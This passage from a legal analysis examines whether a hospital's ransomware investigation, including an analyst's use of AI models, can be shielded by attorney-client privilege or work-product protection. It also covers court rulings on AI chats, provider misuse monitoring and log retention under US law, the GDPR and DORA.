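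Quest had to produce 17 documents in full and one in part, and could withhold 20. Most of the protected documents were internal emails in which staff and in-house lawyers discussed the breach. Emails with an outside party that Quest had engaged mainly for business reasons were not protected. The document produced in part was a draft incident report by Quest's security director. Quest said lawyers had asked for the report, but much of it was factual, so Quest could black out only certain passages. The hospital's draft notes closely resemble this report, which suggests that a judge might go through them paragraph by paragraph.

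In an earlier decision in the same litigation, in 2023, the court held that the company had waived work-product protection for a forensic report. A shorter version had gone to outsiders who might themselves sue, and it revealed the full report's goals, methods and findings. Whether an AI provider is that kind of outsider is a separate question.

Companies gained a stronger precedent in October 2025, when the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the power company FirstEnergy. The case was about internal investigations into a bribery scandal, not a data breach. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), the decision protects an investigation that also serves business purposes, provided that legal risk prompted it and lawyers directed it. The decision also treats sharing factual findings with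 a non-adversary as less of a threat to that protection than sharing a lawyer's analysis.

The article was written by lawyers who defend companies after breaches and have reason to read the decision broadly. It acknowledges that security teams usually respond to an incident before lawyers do, and that plaintiffs will use this to distinguish the case. The difference is real, because a power company can keep generating electricity without finding out who paid a bribe, but the hospital can't safely reconnect its computers until it knows how the ransomware got in. *FirstEnergy* should therefore help most with work that the hospital wouldn't need for recovery.

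Some judges still order disclosure. Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports that a Montana federal judge told Ticketmaster to hand over material on its investigation of a breach at Snowflake, a cloud company that stored its data. The judge also fined Ticketmaster $5,000 for "discovery abuses", so its conduct in the lawsuit may have influenced the disclosure order.

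Trial judges' decisions do not bind judges in other districts, and parties often settle privilege disputes before anyone rules on them. The published cases therefore do not reliably show how often a privilege claim succeeds, though they are a fairly good guide to the evidence a judge will want.

### Australia, Ontario and England

Australian courts protect a document only if its dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation, though it may have had other purposes too. Allens' *Optus class action privilege claims rejected* (2024) describes how the telecoms company Optus failed this test on appeal. The consulting firm Deloitte's report on the Optus breach served several purposes, and evidence from Optus's lawyers about their own purpose was not enough to show that the legal purpose was dominant.

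The health insurer Medibank, which lost customer data to criminals in 2022, had a more mixed result in the Federal Court of Australia's *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025). Medibank hired CrowdStrike within hours of discovering the attack. The statement of work described all of CrowdStrike's work as support for legal advice and included an instruction to label documents with the names of the American protections. The judge was not convinced, because CrowdStrike had come to shut the attackers out and find out whether they had taken data, and it was contacted before the outside lawyers were.

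Five weeks later, those lawyers signed their own letter with CrowdStrike. The judge saw no sign in it that the services had changed, an overlap similar to the one that defeated Premera's claim. But the lawyers then asked CrowdStrike for a report explaining to them which systems the intruders had entered and when. The judge protected that report, and a later one answering the lawyers' follow-up question, because each had its own legal purpose. The information CrowdStrike had collected earlier was still not protected, even where the reports relied on it.

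Medibank also kept certain messages about the ransom demand out of the case. They related to the lawyers' advice to the board on whether paying would be legal. Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) contrasts such narrow, targeted material with three wider reports by Deloitte, which the court did not protect. Medibank had told investors and customers that Deloitte's review would help it learn from the attack. It had also discussed the review's scope with its financial regulator, partly to avoid a second review.

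In the Federal Court of Australia's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), an appeal panel refused to reopen the decision. Deloitte's engagement letter had used the phrase "dominant purpose", but one of the judges wrote that the law gives no "talismanic significance" to such a letter. Medibank's public statements were better evidence of the review's purpose. The same judge doubted that announcing the existence of recommendations, without their substance, had waived privilege in part of one report, but this did not change the result because the report had already failed the purpose test.

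In Ontario, the medical laboratory company LifeLabs tried to stop privacy regulators from publishing details of a 2019 breach by claiming privilege over material that included a CrowdStrike report. A court rejected the claim in 2024, holding that LifeLabs could not shield facts by putting them in a lawyer's file, particularly when the law required it to investigate and report them. A US hospital has similar duties to tell patients and the federal government about a breach, so a regulator or judge could apply the same reasoning.

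England's version of the dominant-purpose test goes back to *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), in which a widow sought the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had prepared the report about equally for safety and for expected litigation, so the House of Lords ordered disclosure. English law also protects communications with outside experts more narrowly than *Kovel* does. It generally requires that litigation already be in reasonable contemplation, which a hospital might not be able to show on the first night.

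### What the hospital could protect

The hospital's lawyers hired the incident-response firm and expected lawsuits from the start. Both facts support protecting the report, but Rutter's and Samsung also hired their investigators through lawyers and still lost protection. A US judge would examine how the firm actually worked.

| What courts examine | Would help the hospital | Would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
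| Who hired and directed the firm | Outside lawyers set the questions and receive the answers | IT staff run the work and copy in the lawyers |
| Scope of work | Tasks that the lawyers need for specific legal advice | The same tasks as in an earlier retainer, or repairs |
| Who paid | The legal budget | The IT or security budget |
| Who received the document | The lawyers and the few people who need their advice | Managers, engineers, insurers and police |
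| Separate business investigation | Another team produces its own record of the breach | One report serves everybody |
| Timing | A specific claim is pending or clearly coming | Nobody knows yet whether data is gone |

No single factor in the table is decisive. The budget is probably the easiest to get right, but it is one of the least persuasive on its own, because moving an invoice to another department does not change the work.

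If the hospital can't afford a second investigation, the Samsung memorandum and the CrowdStrike reports suggest a compromise. The firm could do one technical investigation, which the hospital should expect to disclose, and then write the lawyers a separate document that answers their questions. This would not protect the technical findings, but it could protect the discussion of what they mean for the hospital's liability. The compromise is weakest on timing, because Stroz wrote its memorandum months after the first lawsuit, whereas the analyst is drafting notes on the second day.

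No court in these cases ruled on an investigator's AI transcripts, but judges would probably apply the same distinctions to an analyst's prompts and the model's answers as to any other working document. If so, the claims under US law would look roughly like this, leaving aside the effect of sharing the material with a provider.

| Work done with the model | Claim to protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
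| Finding out how to stop the ransomware and restore backups | Little | The hospital needs the answer even if nobody sues |
| Uploading the malware file | Almost none for the file | Criminals wrote it, and giving it to a lawyer does not make it privileged |
| Uploading log extracts | Almost none for the logs, perhaps some for a lawyer's choice of extracts | Computers recorded them automatically, but the choice may reveal legal strategy |
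| Working out whose records the intruders opened | Weak | The hospital must notify patients anyway |
| Drafting root-cause notes that the lawyers requested | Fair to good for the analysis, none for the facts | The notes help the lawyers advise |
| Writing a repair plan for the IT department | Little | It is ordinary security work |

Unprivileged material does not automatically become public. The hospital can ask a judge to restrict who sees the passwords and patients' names in the logs, and its contract with the firm still applies. But if the patients' lawyers request relevant logs, the hospital can't refuse just because the analyst studied them for its lawyers.

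A single long conversation would make the stronger claims harder to defend. If the analyst asks about restoring backups, then about patients' records, and then has the model draft notes for the lawyers, the transcript looks like one investigation with several purposes. Keeping separate conversations for recovery and for the lawyers' questions would take almost no extra effort, and the lawyers could begin the second with a written request. The content of each conversation would still have to match its purpose, since typing "privileged" at the top of a prompt about backups would help the hospital no more than Mandiant's labels helped Premera.

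A model asked for the cause of a breach may well add a list of fixes that nobody requested. Debevoise advises companies to leave repairs out of the lawyers' investigation, because recommendations for fixing systems weigh against protection. So the analyst should also check the model's output for such a list, and can move it to the recovery team's file, where the engineers need it.

The rules change again if the hospital later calls the analyst to testify as an expert. An expert witness must disclose the basis for their opinions, including the facts or data they considered. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), by the legal-research software company Minerva26, describes a ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents the expert would review. A federal district judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for the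 expert's opinions, but the team had not kept a complete record of them. The hospital could lower this risk by calling a different expert who never worked on the lawyers' notes. If the hospital might need the analyst to testify, the firm should keep its own full record of the prompts, even if the AI provider deletes them.

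## Whether giving privileged material to an AI provider waives protection

The hospital can lose any protection a judge would give the analyst's draft notes by letting the wrong person see them, and the patients' lawyers would argue that the AI provider counts as one. US judges began ruling on this kind of argument in February 2026, but mostly in cases where people used a chatbot without a lawyer's involvement. The hospital's analyst, by contrast, works for lawyers and would normally use a business account.

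### Different tests for privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged letter to an outsider usually loses the privilege in it, even if the outsider is friendly. The main exception covers people who help the client and lawyer communicate, such as a secretary, an interpreter or the accountant in *Kovel*.

Work-product protection is harder to lose, because its purpose is to keep a party's preparation away from its opponent. In *United States v. AT&T* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that showing material to a third party should not be enough on its own to waive the protection. Courts generally ask whether the disclosure went to an adversary or made it substantially more likely that an adversary would get the material. If the hospital's lawyers showed the notes to a public-relations adviser,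 the hospital might lose the privilege but keep the work-product protection.

Waiver also depends on who made the disclosure. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a company's management controls its privilege. If the analyst pasted the notes into a model against the lawyers' instructions, the hospital could argue that it had not waived privilege, though a judge would probably ask whether the hospital had taken reasonable care. The hospital can't make that argument if its lawyers approved the tool.

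### Email, cloud storage and a provider's right to look

Lawyers have sent privileged email through other companies' servers for decades, and courts have generally not treated this as waiver. The company carries or stores the message for its customer, who can reasonably expect the company's staff not to read it. Some legislatures have settled the question by statute. Under section 4548 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules, a communication does not lose its privilege solely because it is sent electronically or because people needed to deliver it may have access to its content.

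The question is harder when a provider reserves the right to read content. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an email company's subscribers had a reasonable expectation of privacy against government searches, even though the company's terms let it access subscriber information to operate and protect its service. But the court suggested that the answer might change if a company announced that it intended to audit, inspect and monitor its subscribers' messages, which is fairly close to what misuse monitoring involves.

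Cases about employees who write to their own lawyers from work accounts support the same conclusion. In *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), a New York bankruptcy court asked whether the employer banned personal use, whether it monitored the account, whether others had a right of access, and whether the employee knew. Other courts have used these questions to reject privilege claims. The last three would weigh against the analyst, since AI providers publish their monitoring rules. However, an employer is often the employee's opponent in the dispute, while an AI provider usually has no stake in a lawsuit between patients and a hospital.

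These cases suggest that a provider can reserve limited access for security without destroying confidentiality, but that regular, announced inspection might destroy it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard arrangements fall between these, because software inspects everything and people may read some of what it flags.

### The first rulings on AI chats

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, had used Claude to prepare defence arguments after he learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. His lawyers had not told him to. The government did not need Anthropic's copy of the conversations because FBI agents had seized about 31 documents recording them when they searched his home in November 2025.

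On attorney-client privilege, Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He also found that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, though he thought this might be a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, he wrote, it "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a professional working as a lawyer's agent, as in *Kovel*.

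Parts of Rakoff's reasoning could also apply to business accounts. He cited a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which found that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats that they voluntarily disclose and the platform retains in the normal course of business. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days arguably retains chats in this way. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The law firm King & Spalding suggests that this footnote may be the opinion's most significant finding. Heppner's lawyer had raised the point only in passing, so other judges may give it less weight.

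Rakoff rejected work-product protection on narrower grounds, because the lawyers had not requested the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy. He did not hold that using Claude waives the protection, although Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* both say he did. The distinction helps the hospital, because its lawyers hired the firm and requested the notes.

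On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result. Sohyon Warner, who was suing a company in an employment case without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT. The company demanded all documents about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, rejected the demand as too late, then gave alternative reasons. He held that the material was protected work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if administrators work somewhere in the background.

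Those administrators would include a reviewer who opens flagged conversations, but Patti did not examine ChatGPT's terms or ask what the administrators could read. He also cited the ordinary rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives attorney-client privilege, so his order helps the hospital claim work-product protection but not privilege.

### Later rulings

In Colorado, Archie Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination, also without a lawyer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) accepted that public AI systems collect user data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not automatically waive work-product protection. She compared AI services to Gmail and cited *Warshak*, while acknowledging that search-and-seizure law is a different framework. She considered a chat very unlikely to reach an adversary unless legal process compels its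 release.

That qualification matters because an opponent can subpoena a stored chat. In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs of a defendant who had no lawyer. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the Colorado reasoning persuasive and quashed the subpoena, though she left open the possibility of a further court order. Her ruling suggests that the provider's copy is protected if the user's would be. The provider's copy is a greater risk for material that was never protected, such as the hospital's logs.

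The ruling closest to an ordinary business case came from the Texas Business Court in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. According to Foley & Lardner, Judge Grant Dorfman read the withheld ChatGPT conversations privately and held that a non-lawyer's chats could be work product. He still ordered the plaintiff to produce some pages that did not qualify and to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first decision of its kind involving a represented party in an ordinary commercial dispute, and attributes the result largely to a Texas rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party".

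| Case | User | Plan | Did a lawyer direct the use? | Provider terms considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Not stated | No | Training and disclosure to third parties allowed | Neither protection applied |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not stated | No lawyer involved | None | Work product, no waiver |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not stated | No lawyer involved | General assumption that public tools collect data | Work product, no automatic waiver |
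| *Tate* | Non-lawyer for a represented business | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | Work product, no waiver, but some pages produced |
| *Assini* | Defendant without a lawyer | Not stated | No lawyer involved | None, beyond the passage quoted from *Morgan* | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

Rakoff's decision in *Heppner* is the only one of the five rulings that decided a claim of attorney-client privilege. Lee and colleagues call it the lone outlier, but the other four concern work product or its New York equivalent, so none of them contradicts it on attorney-client privilege. All five come from trial-level judges, so they do not bind judges elsewhere, and no appeals court appears to have settled the matter.

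Lawyers' own prompts have a stronger claim to protection. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in which the plaintiffs tested whether ChatGPT could summarize their books. The court protected the prompts they had not used as evidence, even though OpenAI ran the service that received them. The ruling offers some reassurance about using a neutral provider, but it is limited evidence because the parties did not argue over whether OpenAI's own logs caused a waiver.

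### Protective orders that limit AI use

A protective order restricts what each side may do with confidential documents it receives during a lawsuit. If the patients sue, they may have to give the hospital their records from other doctors. If a protective order covers those records, the analyst could violate it by pasting them into a model, even if doing so waived no privilege.

Berman (2025), in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*, reports that the *Warner* court banned uploads to any AI platform of documents marked confidential. The later order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* is broader in that it covers all discovery material. Smith (2026) writes in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* that the order bars open-loop tools, roughly those that may keep or reuse what users enter, but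 allows secure closed ones. Smith works for Everlaw, which sells legal software with AI features and benefits from that distinction.

Dominguez Braswell's test in *Morgan* is more detailed. A party may upload confidential information only if the contract bars the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also bar the provider from disclosing inputs to third parties unless disclosure is essential to the service, and must let the user have the information deleted on request. The party must keep written proof of these terms.

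Because Anthropic and OpenAI may both keep flagged text, their default terms would probably fail the deletion requirement. OpenAI's zero data retention might meet the requirement, but Anthropic's probably would not, because it also makes an exception for flagged text. Morgan had proposed banning services that allow any internal human review. The judge found his proposal too limited and vague, and her own clause does not mention human review. Under her clause, a reviewer employed by the provider is arguably not a third party, but an outside contractor might be.

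She also noted that an existing order that broadly forbids disclosure may already prohibit sending documents to an AI provider that stores them. The hospital's lawyers should therefore read any existing order before the analyst continues using a model during the lawsuit. They could ask the court to approve a specific arrangement rather than guess how a judge would classify a security log kept for 30 days.

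### An investigator working for the lawyers

The hospital's case differs from *Heppner* in two ways. Its lawyers can direct the use of the model, and the firm can use a business account whose terms forbid training without permission. *Same Week, Different Frameworks* (Loring, Lee and Ryan, 2026) considers these the strongest available defences and advises documenting both from the first day. National Law Review calls a represented party using enterprise AI the case that matters most, but none of the five rulings clearly decides it.

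If lawyers direct the work, that answers Rakoff's objection to the work-product claim fairly well. It helps less with attorney-client privilege, because the *Kovel* exception has limits. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the Second Circuit refused to protect a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker who supplied useful information but did not translate the client's own information. An analyst who uses a model to explain the hospital's logs to its lawyers is closer to the interpreter. If the analyst asks the model what attackers usually do after stealing a password, the model supplies outside information, much as the banker did.

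Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI model is a tool or an interlocutor. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) argues that AI platforms fit the existing treatment of tools. The firm represented Heppner, so it has a reason to prefer that view. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association article treats a model as an interlocutor that the user consults and that responds. Rakoff did not find the comparison with ordinary software helpful even if accepted, because using a cloud word processor does not make a document privileged.

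Whether a court treats the AI model as a tool or an interlocutor may matter less for the analyst's notes than the terms on which the provider can access them. The notes could be privileged because they help lawyers advise the hospital, regardless of the software the analyst used to write them. But even a word processor would create a confidentiality problem if its maker read customers' drafts. If a judge treated the model as an interlocutor, the hospital could argue that the model was working under the lawyers' direction, like the accountant in *Kovel*.

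The hospital's best argument is that the provider is a supplier bound to secrecy. Companies that host documents also scan them for malware, and few people would say a law firm waives privilege by using one. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* also describes confidentiality as much stronger in enterprise AI services than in public ones. If every supplier with some technical access counted as an outsider, lawyers could hardly use modern office software.

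The patients' lawyers would reply that misuse monitoring does not help anyone give the hospital legal advice. The provider monitors to protect strangers, and the hospital accepted the monitoring in advance. The lawyers could also cite the provider's disclosure terms. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that the terms Rakoff relied on may appear in enterprise agreements too.

A clause that permits disclosure only when the law requires it should do little harm, because compelled disclosure is not voluntary. A clause that lets the provider voluntarily report suspicious conversations to the authorities is riskier. It is closer to the policy in *Heppner*, and it weakens the work-product claim because a regulator that receives the hospital's breach details might later take action against the hospital. One mistaken flag is unlikely to lead to this, and a judge might well decide that it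 does not substantially increase the risk. The firm can still ask for a term requiring notice before any voluntary report.

### What no court has decided

No court appears to have decided whether any of the arrangements below waives protection for an investigator working under lawyers, so the last two columns are estimates based on the older rules.

| Undecided arrangement | Main argument against waiver | Main argument for waiver | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
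|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the text, and only software reviews it | No person has learned the secret | The provider keeps and uses the text for its own purpose | Probably survives under strict terms | Very likely survives |
| A person at the provider reads the text after a flag | The reviewer has a duty of secrecy and a limited task | An outsider has read the advice for a reason unrelated to it | Seriously at risk | Probably survives |
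| The customer holds the log, and the provider's software reads it | The provider cannot freely open the text | The customer still lets another company analyze it | Probably survives, with a better argument than under provider storage | Very likely survives |

In the first arrangement, the patients' lawyers could point to the retention language that Rakoff quoted. The hospital would answer that the policy Rakoff considered allowed training and wide disclosure, and that a short, encrypted log that is neither trained on nor widely disclosed is much closer to email storage. The hospital probably has the better argument, but a judge who starts from Rakoff's footnote could reject it without asking whether a person had looked at the log.

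If the provider's terms allow human review, the patients could argue that the hospital waived the privilege when it accepted those terms, or only when a reviewer opened the file. The first argument would affect every customer on the same terms. The second would require the patients to learn about the review, which the hospital itself may not know about unless the provider gives it an access record. That record helps the hospital prove that nobody opened the file, but if somebody did, the patients can use it as evidence.

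It may also matter whether the reviewer works for the provider or for an outside contractor. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven and does not concern how OpenAI treats a security firm's business account. But a hospital that relies on a provider's promise of confidentiality should ask whether the promise also binds contractors.

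When the customer holds the log, the main risk of waiver may come after the provider flags the firm's activity and the firm chooses what to show in its defence. If the analyst sends the draft notes to prove that the work was legitimate, the firm has disclosed them deliberately, and that is easier to call a waiver than a scan by software is. A short statement that a client authorized the firm to analyze ransomware carries much less risk, because privilege does not usually cover the existence of an engagement, although the firm's contract may require it to keep the engagement confidential.

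### Lawyers' duties of confidentiality

The hospital's lawyers have a duty of confidentiality even where no privilege exists. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, covers all information relating to a client's case. That includes the ransomware sample and the logs, which the lawyers could not withhold as privileged. Lawyers may reveal such information only if the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is impliedly authorized, or an exception applies. They must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to it. Under Rule 5.3, they must take reasonable steps to see that outside assistants, such as the analyst, act consistently with these duties.

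The association applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). It tells lawyers to understand a tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult somebody who does, and to assess who may gain access to what they enter. Lawyers need informed consent before putting client information into a self-learning tool, because a tool trained on one client's secrets might reveal them to others. A general sentence in an engagement letter is not enough. A business account whose prompts aren't used for training avoids most of that risk, but if the provider's staff can open a log, it is still a question whether the lawyer has taken reasonable care.

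Florida's bar dealt with retention more directly in its Ethics Opinion 24-1 (2024), which advises lawyers to investigate a provider's policies on data retention, data sharing and self-learning. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* describes a growing number of US ethics opinions, including Formal Opinion 2025-6 from the New York City Bar, that warn that using public AI tools could waive protection. In England and Wales, the Bar Council has told barristers to be extremely careful not to give privileged or confidential information to generative AI systems, mainly because the systems might reuse it in answers to others.

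Most of this guidance was written for public chatbots and the risk of training on user data, so it helps lawyers less when a provider promises not to train on their text but keeps flagged text for two years. On the safest reading, the lawyers should tell the hospital the longest time its data could be kept and that people might review it, then get its specific consent. That consent would satisfy Rule 1.6 and could also satisfy the firm's contract. It would not prevent waiver, because a disclosure the client agrees to is voluntary.

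### Two federal models for a statutory fix

Congress could settle the question by passing a law under which an AI provider's misuse monitoring does not waive protection. Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, already limits waiver in some situations. A party that accidentally discloses privileged material in a federal case keeps the protection if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. Rule 502(d) also lets a federal judge order that a disclosure connected with the pending case does not waive protection, and that order binds other federal and state courts.

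Rule 502 does little for the hospital on the first night because there is no pending case, the provider is not a federal agency, and the analyst sends the notes on purpose. Once the patients sue in federal court, the hospital could request a 502(d) order covering its experts' use of a particular AI service. A judge might agree that this use is connected with the case, but lawyers usually seek these orders for documents they hand to the other side. A private agreement between the hospital and the provider would not bind the patients.

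The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share defensive measures and technical signs of attacks with the federal government and one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists safeguards against waiver of legal privileges among the Act's protections. The non-waiver clause covers this material when a company provides it to the federal government, but not when a company gives it to an AI provider. Draft notes about the hospital's liability would mostly not count as either type of material anyway.

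The Act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. It had lapsed from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and again for several days after January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved its expiry from September 30, 2026 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

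The Act preserves its protections for information shared before a lapse, which limits the harm from these gaps. But a hospital's lawyers can't rely on a safeguard that may have lapsed when the next attack happens. A permanent law would serve them better, and it could build on the simpler wording of New York's email statute. Such a law could establish that a provider's storage or inspection of privileged material does not by itself waive protection, as long as the provider acts only to deliver the service or detect misuse and keeps the material confidential.

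The law would protect only material that was already privileged or work product before the analyst sent it, and patients could still obtain the underlying facts. These limits respond to an objection plaintiffs' lawyers might raise, that the law would help companies hide their failures. A more serious objection is that a blanket rule would give customers one less reason to demand tighter limits on human review. Congress could address this by always preserving protection when the review is automated, but preserving it after human review only if the provider records each access and tells the customer.

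## Laws that limit, require or freeze retained logs

Even if a law settled the waiver question, the provider would still hold a copy of the hospital's files. Privacy laws limit how long the provider may keep that copy. A few safety laws require it to keep certain records, and a court can order it to stop deleting anything.

### How EU privacy law limits a misuse log

If the same ransomware hits a hospital in Dublin, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the patients' names in the logs. The hospital is the controller, the incident-response firm is normally its processor, and the AI provider is the firm's subprocessor.

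Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets AI providers keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, but it sets no number of days. Willing overstates the rule in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's covered models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The regulation protects personal data, not company secrets, and allows storage for a good enough reason. The hospital needs nothing from the provider's copy once the analyst has an answer, so misuse monitoring has to be the reason for keeping it. Thirty days is probably defensible for finding attacks that unfold across many requests, but two years would be hard to defend for a ransomware analysis that a reviewer has already cleared.

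Article 28 regulates the contracts between these companies. A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, must bind its staff to confidentiality, and must delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires storage. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a subprocessor, and must impose the same data-protection obligations on that subprocessor. The firm therefore needs the hospital's authorisation before it sends the log extracts, even if the provider deletes them immediately.

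The authorisation also has to cover new suppliers that the provider takes on. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives customers 15 days to object to a new subprocessor and treats silence as consent. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives them 30 days. A firm that has promised its clients 30 days to object will miss Anthropic's deadline if it waits the full period for their answers.

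The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and a file name in a hospital's logs that pairs a patient with a department is health data. Anthropic's addendum lists no such sensitive categories in its description of the processing, and OpenAI's describes sensitive data as something a user might include "unexpectedly". A firm that regularly investigates breaches at hospitals should have the description changed, because it can expect to submit health data.

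### Whether monitoring makes the provider a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides why and how to use personal data breaks the law and is treated as a controller for that use. Misuse monitoring may have this effect, depending on whose purpose it serves.

The providers' contracts treat monitoring as part of the service. Under Anthropic's addendum, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor, whose work includes maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service. That could cover misuse checks. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) explicitly listed abuse monitoring among the things OpenAI did on the customer's behalf. The version in force since January 2026 drops that wording and refers only to delivering the services, although it counts the main agreement as part of the customer's instructions.

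The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. According to its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), contract terms can help identify the controller but do not always decide the question. The EDPB interprets acting on someone's behalf as serving that person's interest. In one of its examples, a client's contract calls an advertising company a processor, but the company also uses the client's customer database to develop its own business. The company therefore becomes a controller for that use and infringes the GDPR.

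In another of its examples, which is closer to an AI service, a town uses a standard cloud service for its schools. The town must make sure the cloud company follows the town's instructions on storage and deletion, whatever the standard product offers. An AI provider that insists on storing every prompt for 30 days is deciding the storage period itself.

Providers can reasonably reply that the EDPB also accepts that a processor may offer a ready-made service, as long as the customer actively approves how it works. An administrator who turns on retention for one of Anthropic's covered models has arguably given that approval. The monitoring also helps customers whose keys have been stolen, so strangers aren't the only people who benefit.

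That answer is weakest for data kept after the contract ends. In its addendum, Anthropic promises to delete customer data within 30 days after the agreement ends, except where keeping it is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". But Article 28 lets a processor keep data after the service ends only if EU or national law requires it. It is also hard to say that Anthropic is still acting on the firm's instructions once the firm has closed its account.

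A provider is probably both a processor and a controller, which the EDPB allows when one company does different things with the same data. It can plausibly remain a processor when it checks whether a thief is using the firm's account, but it looks much more like a controller when it keeps the hospital's text to protect other people or investigate another customer. Preventing its staff from reading the text would not change this, because under the EDPB's guidelines a company can be a controller without access to the data.

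No EU regulator appears to have ruled specifically on AI misuse monitoring, but a dispute over office software gives some indication of what one would look for. In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had not specified clearly enough what personal data Microsoft collected through Microsoft 365, or why. The Supervisor accepted a revised arrangement in 2025. A regulator that took the same approach to AI would want the contract to describe the monitoring rather than just mention "maintaining" a service.

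If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis for the monitoring. For ordinary personal data it could rely on its legitimate interests, since the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as one. Using health data is harder to justify because Article 9 forbids it unless a listed exception applies, and the list contains no general exception for legitimate interests. The provider might also have to tell patients that it holds their data, and the hospital would have to justify giving the data to another controller.

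A provider can avoid these duties by remaining a processor, but then it has to follow the hospital's instructions about deletion and can't easily insist on its own retention rule. Microsoft comes close to acknowledging this problem in its documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, where it recognises that some customers may not have the right to let it store prompts and have people review them. Eligible customers can apply for modified monitoring, but Microsoft warns that detecting abuse without human review may be less accurate.

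### Extra rules for banks and patient data

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It regulates their contracts with technology suppliers but sets no maximum storage period. Article 28 requires a financial company to keep a register of these contracts, and Article 30 requires each contract to state where the supplier will process and store data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the company and its supervisors must also be able to inspect the supplier.

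A misuse log may be another place where a bank's data is stored, so an incident-response firm that serves the bank under a standing contract should expect questions about where the AI provider keeps the log and who can audit it. Anthropic's addendum normally allows a customer one audit a year, plus another if there are signs of non-compliance or a privacy regulator requires it. A banking supervisor isn't obviously a privacy regulator, so the bank would need separate terms. DORA's effect on a single emergency investigation is less clear, because DORA covers ongoing technology services.

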